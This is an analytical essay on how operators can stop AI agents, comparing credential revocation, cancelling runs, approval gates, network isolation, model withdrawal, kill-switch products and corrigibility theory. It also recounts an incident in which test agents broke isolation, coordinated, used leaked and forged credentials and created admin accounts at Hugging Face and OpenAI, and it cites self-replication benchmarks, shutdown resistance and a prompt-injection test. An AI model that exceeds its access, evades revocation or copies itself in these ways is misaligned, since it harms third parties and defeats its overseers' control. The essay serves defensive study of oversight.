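Barriers may not stop the backup script either. If the agent set it up under the finance manager's approval, the payment service can refuse the script's orders along with all other work under that approval. But if the script has its own credential from the operations manager, it acts under an authority that nobody has retired. Zhu and Wang's verifying program could then correctly return "stopped" for the finance manager's approval while lamps ordered under the operations manager's authority still arrive.

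Lu advises checking for leftover work after an urgent shutdown, so that the check doesn't delay it. This is sensible for most jobs, but one set to run when the agent goes silent may finish before anyone checks, so people need to know about such jobs in advance. Where the records have gaps, Lu expects a shutdown to interrupt some unrelated tasks too, because nobody can tell which tasks belong to the agent.

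Some systems depend on an agent even though the agent never triggers them. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent keeps a customer's record up to date, and a separate renewal system reads that record every Monday. After someone deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps sending quotes based on a record that nobody maintains. A list of the agent's jobs would not include the renewal system, because the agent never started it. To find it, someone has to check which systems read the data the agent writes.

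## Copies of an agent and credentials its operator never issued

Suppose the finance manager has cancelled the noon order, switched off the backup script and checked every system that reads the agent's data. Lamps may still arrive if another copy of the purchasing agent is running at a different branch. Starting a copy takes seconds, and each copy can have its own credentials. Premise 4 holds only if the agent can't continue through another copy or credential, and that depends partly on what people mean by "the agent".

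### What counts as the same agent

An order to stop the purchasing agent could refer to any of four things:

- the model, which the supplier may also be using for its own sales agent
- the configured agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, its tools and its registration as `purchasing-07`
- one running instance, such as the session that began this morning for the third floor
- the company's account with the payment service, which the invoicing script also uses

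Chan and colleagues define an instance as a context window (the text a model is working from) plus the user who started it. This definition is narrower than most people would expect. If the office manager has the model regenerate a reply, the second reply comes from a new instance.

Most credentials are too coarse to identify a single session. API tokens usually identify a user or a device, and user accounts only separate one user's systems from another's. A payment service can therefore close the company's account or refuse `purchasing-07`, but it may be unable to block one session while allowing others.

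How many copies of an agent to stop depends on what went wrong. If a planted email has hijacked one instance, the others are probably fine. If somebody wrote a bad instruction into the agent's settings, every instance with those settings has the problem. A fault from the model's training can appear in agents at unrelated companies, and no single issuer has a credential that covers them all.

Chan and colleagues treat instances as independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a user's bank account. That exception covers a lot of ordinary business use. Two instances that each obey a $2,000 limit can together spend $4,000 of the same company's money. An instance can also save its notes in a shared folder for the next one to continue the work, so revoking only the first instance's credential may achieve little.

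### A hundred copies

Suppose the company now has a hundred branches and runs one copy of the purchasing agent at each. What revocation achieves depends on how the copies get their access:

| Situation | What the operator revokes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 copies share one key, and one copy is misbehaving | The key | All 100 stop, including 99 that did nothing wrong |
| Each copy has its own credential, but the company's list has only 99 of them | The 99 on the list | One copy keeps ordering |
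| Someone has copied one branch's token to another computer | That token | The branch's copy and the one elsewhere both stop |
| One copy has found a credential that another organisation issued | All 100 of the company's credentials | That copy can still use the other credential |

After the operator revokes a shared key, the 99 copies that were working properly need a new one. If the operator puts it in a settings file that all the copies read, the misbehaving copy gets it too. The operator has to exclude that copy first, but can't identify it from the shared key.

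Separate credentials solve that problem but require a complete list of copies. With a hundred copies, a list that is 99 percent complete omits one, which can make 1,800 calls an hour at one call every two seconds. If each copy independently has a probability *q* of being on the list, the chance that all *n* copies are on it is *q*ⁿ. For *q* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is about 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance of listing all hundred, the company would need *q* to be about 0.9995. Real omissions aren't independent, since one forgotten script may have started ten copies, but the formula shows why a list that is very likely to include any given copy can still be unlikely to include all of them.

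If all hundred credentials come from one approval, the company doesn't have to rely on its list. The finance manager withdraws the approval, which ends access for every copy, including the unlisted one. The operator then issues new credentials only to copies that somebody can account for. Until it does, 99 branches can't order anything.

An operator can revoke a copied token without knowing where the other computer is, because the service will then refuse the token from anywhere. It is harder to find out that someone copied a token, and which one. The OAuth 2.1 draft describes one way to detect copying. The issuer replaces a refresh token every time a program uses it. If an old refresh token turns up later, two parties probably hold copies, and the issuer can cancel the current token. The issuer can't tell which party is the thief, so both lose access.

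In the fourth case, the copy finds another customer's password for the supplier's website in a spreadsheet left online. The supplier sees a valid login from a customer it knows. The purchasing agent's operator did not issue that password, can't revoke it, and may not know the agent has it. The self-hosted agent with its own wallet is an extreme version of this case, because no issuer can cancel its key.

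### Tying credentials to keys and machines

Tying each token to a private key, as the OAuth 2.1 draft recommends, stops a thief who has only the token from using it. But if the key is in a file next to the token, the thief can take both, and copying a virtual machine copies both. A security chip that signs requests but never releases the key prevents the key from being copied.

Even then, a copy elsewhere can have a program on the original machine sign its requests, and the service can't distinguish them from the original agent's. The operator is still better off, because the copy now depends on a machine and a key that the operator knows about, and revoking that key cuts off both the copy and the original.

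An issuer can also require attestation, a signed statement from a machine's hardware about which software the machine is running. If the issuer gives credentials only to machines that run approved software, a copy on a rented server elsewhere gets none. However, the statement doesn't cover what the model has read, so an agent hijacked by a planted email still passes, because it runs the same program on the same machine. Fifty extra copies on an approved machine would also pass, unless the issuer limits how many credentials each machine may have.

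Neither measure helps at a service that accepts a plain API key or password.

### A separate identity for each instance

Separate identities let an operator stop one branch's copy and leave the others running. The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose could also record which instance created which. If one instance starts a hundred others to run an influence campaign, an investigator who finds any one of them could trace it to the original and from there to the rest.

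Chan and colleagues would also let the information in an ID apply at different levels. An incident might concern one instance, all of a user's instances, or every instance of a particular version. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft but can also lead to records about its systems. A service that has trouble with one instance could use this information to decide whether to worry about others of the same version.

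An ID is of little use if another instance can present it. Chan and colleagues call this "instance spoofing", and distinguish it from forging a new ID or altering a real one on its way to the service. A digital signature exposes a forgery, but a stolen ID still has a valid signature. They suggest binding the ID to the instance's output, using existing standards for recording where content came from. The service also has to trust whoever issued the ID, since a dishonest operator could sign false information.

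An operator that gives agents separate identities still needs a complete list. A hundred identities means a hundred entries to keep up to date, and a copy that somebody starts outside the official system isn't on the list.

### Coming back under a new name

If the issuer deletes `purchasing-07` and lets any program register itself, the same program can return a minute later as `purchasing-08`. The issuer can make this harder by requiring a person to approve each registration, checking who the operator is, or refusing new registrations from the same operator until someone has reviewed the case.

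To recognise a returning agent, the issuer needs something that stays the same when the name changes, such as the operator's identity, a payment card or the key in a machine's security chip. An operator can easily replace a card or a machine. Checking identities is more robust, but it makes every honest customer hand over personal information. A ban at one issuer has no effect at another unless the two share records.

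None of these barriers affects accounts that already exist. An agent that has obtained a real customer's credential doesn't need to register.

### Can an agent copy itself?

So far people have made the copies, but an agent might also make its own. If it copies only the program around the model, the new copy still needs a revocable credential from the company that runs the model. If it copies the model's weights to a computer it controls, the new copy needs no such credential.

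The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills an agent would need to copy itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the weights, setting up a copy on a new computer and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when given only the hardest versions of the tasks.

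The models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some sellers require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Their difficulty with identity checks matters most here, because these checks are a barrier to registration of the kind described above. The barrier appeared to be holding, at least against models from early 2025.

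AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It added that the models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests used simplified settings, and completing each step separately is easier than completing them all in a row while people try to stop the model. But that assessment covered the models of 2025, and AI companies have since released considerably more capable ones.

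An agent doesn't have to copy itself for there to be many copies, because operators start large numbers of them for ordinary reasons.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally on cybersecurity tasks broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, but the test left out the filters that customers get.

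METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the research model's share at about 95 percent in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes no agent copying its own weights, so the large number of copies came from the way OpenAI ran the test.

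Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. They didn't check OpenAI's report, so the account of OpenAI's revocations relies on what OpenAI reported.

#### The revocation of 5 July

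The agents could install software through an internal package service. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for this service. In late June, agents used that shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential and then created accounts of their own. Their activity overloaded the service late on 4 July.

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new workloads. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the revocation to 4 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI's later, more detailed report dates the outage to the 4th and the revocation to the 5th.

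OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet and set up a new message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they set it up through requests that needed no login, so there was no credential to revoke. A day later, the rebuilt service issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year, but attempts to gain administrator rights with them failed.

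Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a revoked credential ever worked again. The revocation seems to have disabled the credentials it covered, and the activity resumed because the new route didn't depend on them. Premise 1 failed here as much as premise 4 did.

It also shows why it matters what counts as "the same agent". All but one of the transcripts that METR studied begin on the evening of 7 July or later, after the revocation, and OpenAI had started those instances without the old shared credential. The rebuild had also erased the old messages. But the instances ran the same research model, and revoking credentials had not changed what it had learned. OpenAI had trained it while agents still had the earlier message board and internet access, and later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. This probably made the new instances more likely to produce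 the idea of a message board.

Instances also took over one another's work. METR describes an agent that was running low on its computing budget when a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent at that point would have changed little. The agents also had trouble telling one another apart, and after impersonations they began to sign some of their messages cryptographically.

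#### Credentials that belonged to other people

By 9 July the agents had a leaked credential for a stranger's account at a storage service. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services as part of the incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and stage material, and another to store data. They only read from the other two accounts and didn't use them against Hugging Face.

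In the fourth of the hundred-copy cases, OpenAI hadn't issued any of the credentials, so it could only notify the services that had.

The agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face rejected some of the attempts as bot activity because the requests came from an OpenAI server, but by then the agents already had real users' tokens with permission to write to the site.

An issuer can reduce this risk by searching public pages for its own tokens and revoking any it finds. The 14 tokens were on Hugging Face's own site, but OpenAI says the agent "reconstructed" them, which suggests that a search for complete tokens might have missed them.

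Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took many more credentials from inside Hugging Face's systems. These included credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging platform, as well as dozens of API keys for other companies' services. Each service had its own issuer, so somebody had to revoke and replace its credentials separately.

#### What happened when Hugging Face revoked its keys

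Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. METR found that several agents noticed, including one that told the others a token was now conclusively invalid. Another considered making a new token but decided to wait, and a third mistook the refusal for a sign that the service was overloaded. Revocation worked on every agent that had a copy of a revoked key, and Hugging Face didn't need to know how many such agents there were or where they were running.

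We can't credit the revocation with ending the attack, though, because most of the active agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know what it was. The lockout is therefore good evidence that a refused token stays refused, but we can infer little from it about what 700 active agents would have done next.

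Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face replaced the compromised credentials and then began replacing its secrets more broadly. The wider effort makes sense because a company can rarely be sure which secrets an intruder copied during a break-in.

#### Tokens the agents made for themselves

Also on 13 July, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign its tokens. With it, they could issue their own tokens that the service would accept as genuine, including an administrator's token.

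On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that they didn't need to maintain permanent access to the service, because they could make a new credential whenever they wanted one. Revoking these tokens one at a time would therefore not keep such agents out. The operator has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with it, just as revoking a shared key also cuts off the copies that weren't misbehaving.

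The same day, agents read 956 secrets from a store where OpenAI kept credentials for other systems. At a minute each, replacing them would take one person about sixteen hours. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Revoking only the credentials OpenAI had knowingly issued would have left those accounts in place.

#### The request of 20 July

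Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials while searching files from the stranger's storage account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Until then, OpenAI hadn't known that its own agents were behind it.

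The operator's request came a week after the lockout. Hugging Face could act sooner because it had issued the keys and had noticed the intrusion on its own systems. If it had waited to hear from whoever was running the agents, the keys would presumably have kept working for another week.

OpenAI then had to find the remaining copies of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more saved version still in use and shut it down. It was receiving little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

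## How revocation compares with other ways of stopping an agent

OpenAI stopped the last saved version of its research model by shutting it down. Shutting down a copy works whatever credentials it holds, but somebody has to find the copy first. Revoking keys let Hugging Face lock out agents without knowing where they were running, but only from the services that had accepted those keys.

Other ways of stopping an agent fail for different reasons than revocation does. An operator who knows those reasons can choose a second method that still works when revocation fails.

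### Cancelling the run

The office manager sees the lamp orders piling up and clicks the stop button in the agent's chat window. This cancels the run, which is the agent's current attempt at a task. He doesn't need access to the issuer or the server, and he can undo the cancellation just by giving the agent the task again.

A stop button works through the agent's framework, the software that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and keeps track of the task. The button can work regardless of what the model outputs, but the framework has to be able to interrupt whatever is in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. In all six, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

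In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running on its own thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. Three of the frameworks stopped cleanly when Khan wrote the tool to hand back control regularly, but the JavaScript version didn't stop cleanly even then. Whether the stop button works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote one tool, which the office manager can't see.

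Frameworks varied even more in how they handled time limits. OpenAI's framework won't apply its own time limit to a tool it can't interrupt, which seems the honest choice. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool finished, then reported a timeout even though the action had gone through.

Cancelling one run doesn't stop other copies of the agent. It stops sub-agents only if the framework passes the cancellation on and their services act on it. The agent's tokens stay valid, so a new run can start ordering lamps immediately.

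### Approving each action

An operator can instead have the framework pause before every sensitive action until a person approves it. This can prevent even the first bad order, because nobody has to notice a problem beforehand. But if the purchasing agent places 200 orders a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, someone spends an hour and forty minutes a day checking them, and will probably check the later ones less carefully.

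Approval also has to block the agent's other actions while the person decides. Five of the six frameworks can pause before an action, but Khan found that in all five a parallel action could take effect during the pause. In the sixth, CrewAI, the person gives feedback only after a tool has run, so there was no such pause to test.

#### How an action gets past the pause

Suppose a developer has built the purchasing workflow with two branches that run in the same step. One asks the finance manager to approve the purchase, and the other sends the order to the supplier.

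1. The framework starts both branches together to save time.
2. The first branch reaches the approval request and pauses.
3. The second branch contains no approval request, so it sends the order.
4. The framework reports that the run is paused and shows the finance manager the request.
5. She rejects it, but the supplier already has the order.

She couldn't have prevented this by answering faster, because the order goes out before she sees the request.

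To find out which actions still run during an approval pause, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. A developer using LangGraph can therefore avoid the fault by putting the order after the approval on the same branch.

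Both versions of LangGraph also restart a paused step from the beginning when the run resumes, so an action that comes before the approval request in that step, such as placing an order, happens twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart.

#### How often models trigger the fault

Developers don't always choose the layout, because a model can call several tools in one turn and the framework may run them in parallel. Khan gave four models three tasks that had produced such calls in earlier tests. When a model called a sensitive action and a harmless lookup together, a LangGraph workflow ran the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another.

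The sensitive action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of the 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Every parallel request led to a leak, which was almost certain given how Khan had arranged the branches. The total therefore measures how often these models make parallel requests on these three tasks, and most of it comes from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

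Ordinary tasks rarely triggered the fault. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines, and recorded 431 turns in which they used tools. The models usually looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. They requested a sensitive action in 71 turns, but never together with a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with a sensitive action, while Claude never did.

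That habit offers little protection. In five further tasks that each called for two sensitive actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a customer's message, GPT-4o produced the dangerous combination in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini. However, Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, and none described an action that went through while a person was deciding.

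#### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before it takes effect. SoundGate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, and keeps refusing it after a rejection. It also refuses repeats of actions it has already released, and any action from a run that someone has cancelled. Lookups and the agent's other work continue in the meantime.

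With SoundGate, no sensitive action got through during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs. Khan also ran the gate in 20 simulated retail conversations to see whether it obstructs legitimate work. It released all 20 changes the agent made, adding about a millisecond to each.

These results depend on every action passing through the gate. Connecting a framework takes about 22 lines of Python, but the developer then has to route each tool through that code, and a forgotten tool acts without permission or warning. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that somebody notices.

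Khan, an independent researcher, wrote both the gate and its tests. The evidence against the frameworks is stronger than the evidence for the gate, since small fixed programs reproduce the frameworks' faults without any model. The gate can't recall an action it has released, and if it breaks down, every action that needs it has to wait. It also doesn't control the supplier's programs, so it wouldn't have stopped the order that the purchasing agent had left in the supplier's queue for noon.

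### Ending the process

When the coding agent deletes unsaved work from the developer's laptop, no outside service is involved that could refuse the request. The operating system can still stop the agent by ending its process (the running program). Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can do this, and it works without the agent's cooperation because the program gets no more processor time.

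The harm from stopping an agent can depend heavily on timing. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) contrasts an escalator, which people can generally stop safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak the operators feared. An agent halfway through moving a customer database is more like the plant. If it has deleted the old records but not yet written all the new ones, ending the process may do more damage than letting it finish.

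The agent's tokens remain valid after its process ends, and any copy that has them can still use them. Many servers also run a program that restarts crashed software, which could bring the agent back within seconds. Programs that the agent started separately may keep running throughout.

Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, deals with part of this by combining the two methods. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), OpenShell issues new credentials whenever a sandbox restarts, and the old ones stop working.

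### Cutting network access

Isolating the agent's machine from the network prevents some actions that revocation does not. The agent can no longer reach public web pages or contact forms, which don't require a credential. It also can't use a stolen password, even if the operator doesn't know it has one. If its model runs in another company's data centre, the agent loses access to the model too. A network administrator or a hosting company can impose the block without the agent's cooperation and lift it in moments.

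The network block covers only the machines behind it. Copies of the agent at other branches, the carrier's delivery agent and jobs in the supplier's queue all continue, as does any damage to local files. A program without network access may also be able to pass work to another program that has it. Khan's test tool could get around a network block through a file, a local connection or shared memory, until further restrictions closed all three routes.

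If the operator manages the machine over the same network as the agent, isolation may keep him from ending the process or reading its logs, so he needs a separate connection for that. Isolation also stops the agent's hourly signal, which could start the backup script just as a revocation could.

### Withdrawing the model or the computers

The company that runs an agent's model can refuse one customer's requests or withdraw the model from everyone. Withdrawing it prevents every agent that uses the model from making its next decision, including copies that nobody has listed.

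On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. The withdrawal affected far more people than the order covered because, as with revoking a shared key, Anthropic couldn't cut off some users without cutting off the rest.

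Withdrawing a model fails if the agent's program can switch to another company's model, or if whoever runs the agent has downloaded the weights. Somebody then has to switch off the computers. A data-centre operator can do this without the agent's cooperation, but has to know which machines to switch off. Everything else running on those machines stops as well.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building this control into AI chips. A chip would need a valid licence to operate, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The licence would resemble a credential that lapses unless it is renewed, and it could stop even the self-hosted agent with its own wallet. But the chips would have to withstand sophisticated tampering, and the countries with access to them would need to agree to put the mechanism in all the most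 advanced ones. It would not affect chips already in use without it.

### Training agents to accept shutdown

A developer can also try to build an agent that lets people stop it. Researchers call such an agent corrigible. The theory of corrigibility starts from Stephen Omohundro's observation that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off.

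Soares and colleagues turned this into a design problem in 2015 by asking for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, for an agent with a shutdown button. As *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) summarises their criteria, the function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also ensure that any new agents it creates shut down when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed this last requirement, and concluded that the problem was wide open.

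One approach is to make the agent indifferent to being shut down. Suppose it expects 100 points for finishing the lamp order and none for shutting down. If the designer adds 100 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, the agent gains nothing by resisting, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a simple version of this scheme can still leave the agent with an incentive to avoid the button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can secure shutdown if several conditions hold, including that people can still shut down the agent's sub-agents. An indifferent agent doesn't prepare for shutdown orders, so it may create sub-agents that ignore them.

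#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes a different approach, in which the agent is unsure what people want and treats their decision to switch it off as information. Let *U* be the unknown value of an action, and let being switched off be worth zero. If the person always decides correctly, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the average value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone.

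Suppose the agent thinks an order has a 60 percent chance of earning the company $1,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing it $1,000. Ordering without asking is worth $200 on average. If the finance manager blocks the order if it is bad and allows it if it is good, waiting for her is worth $600 on average. But if she decides wrongly with probability *p*, waiting is worth only 600 − 1,000*p* dollars, and the agent does better by ordering without asking once *p* exceeds 0.4. An agent that is certain the order is good gains nothing by waiting.

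*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to people who behave irrationally. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers disagree about whether the agent's reliance on its own interpretation of the human is a strength or a flaw. This reliance is harmless only if the agent has a sound idea of what it might be wrong about.

These papers describe idealised agents. Developers can't directly edit a language model's utility function, so they rely on training, whose results are harder to verify. Controlled experiments have found that some advanced models resist or evade shutdown. Training has one advantage over every other method here, because its effects are present in every copy of the model, wherever it runs. But even an agent that is fully willing to stop can't recall an order that its framework sent during a pause.

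### The methods side by side

| Method | Who can use it | Needs the agent's cooperation? | Copies and delegates | What can keep running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Issuer, or an account owner or operator with access to it | No | All copies using the credential; delegates only if their tokens fail too | Local work, services without a login, queued jobs | Issue new credentials |
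| Cancelling the run | User or operator | The framework's, not the model's | Usually one run; delegates if the framework tells them | Tools already at work, other runs | Start the task again |
| Approving each action | Approver chosen by the operator | No, if every action passes through the check | Only agents behind the same check | Actions that bypass the check | Approve a new request |
| Ending the process | Administrator of the machine | No | One process, plus any others the administrator finds | Copies and jobs elsewhere; tokens stay valid | Restart, with unsaved work lost |
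| Cutting network access | Network administrator or hosting company | No | Everything behind the block | Local work, jobs held by other services | Lift the block |
| Withdrawing the model | Company that runs the model | No | Every agent using it through that company | Programs already started, downloaded models | Restore access |
| Switching off the computers | Their owner or the data-centre operator | No | Everything on those machines | Copies and jobs elsewhere | Restart, with unsaved work lost |
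| Training for shutdown | Developer of the model | Yes | Every copy; new sub-agents are doubtful | Whatever the agent fails to wind up | Tell the agent to resume |

### The kill switches on sale

Security companies released many "kill switches" for agents in 2026. The term covers several of the methods in the table, so a buyer has to find out which one a product uses.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that cuts off a single agent's access to its model. The agent's requests to the model pass through a gateway called a model proxy, which can refuse them. According to the product's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a person reviews a flagged agent before blocking it and can restore its access afterwards.

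In a blog post promoting the switch, MuleSoft claims that no proxy in the system will carry a blocked agent's traffic. According to the documentation, however, the block works only at proxies where an administrator has installed it, and only on gateways that the customer manages. It compares identifiers character by character, so an agent could get past it by presenting another agent's token. An agent could also avoid the block by reaching a model through another route. MuleSoft also promises in the blog post that one click returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. That can't apply to the outside world, because restoring the agent doesn't cancel an order it had already placed.

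DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* describes a switch that stops a running agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts it off from the company's network. The stop function currently works at a gateway and cannot yet end the agent on the computer where it runs, so it may not be able to stop a coding agent that is deleting local files. The restart ban helps against software that revives a stopped process, but it covers only the machines that the administrator names.

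JetStream's switch is the product closest to credential revocation. In Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), the company says that the switch removes one agent's permissions without affecting others and that the change is reversible. The switch relies on a map of what each agent can access, so a credential missing from the map would presumably keep working.

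Straiker's switch can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools or take it offline, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. In its announcement, Straiker (2026) says this takes seconds and leaves the decision to a security employee. The company also reports that agents exceeded their authority in 85 percent of successful attack scenarios. This figure covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often agents exceed their authority overall.

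Nvidia's Sentry monitors agents from hardware separate from the machine they run on, and Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. The separation matters because an agent with full rights on its own machine could tamper with an off switch installed there.

Most of this account comes from the sellers, who have an obvious interest in it, as do their critics. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time. Check Point, a security company that offers an alternative, argues in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that a kill switch should be the last resort. Check Point would stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, but it considers overeager agents much more common and would rather block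 their dangerous actions and suggest safe ones.

In Check Point's experiments, suggesting a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. These were laboratory tests, so they don't establish how a product would perform. Check Point's warning about overuse is still plausible, because employees will look for ways around a switch that keeps interrupting useful work.

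### No single plug

Critics of the kill switch say there is no single thing to switch off. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide. Perez reaches a similar conclusion from the history of stopping machines. Control over an agent is spread among the model company, the operator, cloud services and others, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez would therefore require a working way to stop the agent at each of those points.

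The objection holds for stopping an agent everywhere, but it is weaker for stopping a particular action, because a system spread over many machines may still depend on one service to take that action. A hundred copies of the purchasing agent can't spend the company's money if the payment service refuses them all.

This is also why it is not enough for a law or contract to require "a kill switch". It would also need to specify the activity to be stopped and the party that can refuse that activity.

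### Which methods to combine

What to add to revocation depends on what the agent can still do without its credentials:

- If it can damage the machine it runs on, end the process.
- If it uses services without a login, or may hold stolen credentials, cut its network access.
- If there may be unlisted copies, withdraw the approval they share and ask the company that runs the model to refuse them.
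- If one action could do serious harm before anyone notices, require approval for that action, at a gate the agent can't bypass.
- If it runs on a downloaded model and pays from its own wallet, ask the hosting company to act.

None of these removes a job from another company's queue, or proves that such work has stopped.

For a hijacked purchasing agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Switch off any job that would start when the agent falls silent.
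2. Suspend the agent at the gateway or the payment service. Because this is easy to undo, the person on duty can do it on suspicion alone.
3. Withdraw the approval at the issuer and block new registrations. If the operator ends the process first, the agent may restart and collect new tokens.
4. Isolate the machine straight away, before the agent can look for another credential. Its memory stays intact for investigators.
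5. End the process, prevent it from restarting and look for copies.
6. Ask the supplier and the carrier to cancel whatever they still hold.

The second step shouldn't wait for certainty. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. At one call every two seconds, an agent can make 900 calls in that time. A temporary automatic suspension would be safer where stopping an agent by mistake would do little harm.

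Which step should come first depends on how dangerous the situation is. If the coding agent is deleting files, the developer should end its process first and revoke its tokens afterwards. If the purchasing agent has only made a mistake, it can cancel its own orders before it loses access.

A planned retirement can be slower still. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, recommends that companies review an agent's last 60 days of activity to see who depends on it. He would then have them deactivate the agent without deleting it, so that they can restore it if something breaks.

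Before restarting a hijacked agent, someone also has to check what it left behind. Lu warns that saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings can influence other agents after a run has ended. If the planted email is still in the purchasing agent's notes, a new token will let it order the lamps again.

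## Who may revoke, on what evidence, and with what legal effect

Someone has to decide whether the purchasing agent gets that new token, just as someone had to decide to cancel the old one. Premise 5 requires someone entitled to revoke the credential to notice the problem in time and act. The office manager may notice first, after finding lamps stacked in the corridor, but has no access to the issuer. The finance manager has access but may be on a flight.

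### Who can withdraw what

Nobody holds a general power to revoke an agent. Each party can withdraw only what it grants or controls:

| Party | In the lamp example | What it can withdraw | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The office manager | The task he gave the agent | The company's approval |
| Operator | The company, through the finance manager | Its approval and the agent's registration | A password the agent found elsewhere |
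| Issuer | The payment service's issuer | The tokens it granted | The supplier's tokens |
| Relying service | The payment service or the supplier | Its own acceptance of the agent's requests, even with a valid token | The agent's access to other services |
| Model developer | The company that runs the model | Access to the model | Orders the agent has already placed |
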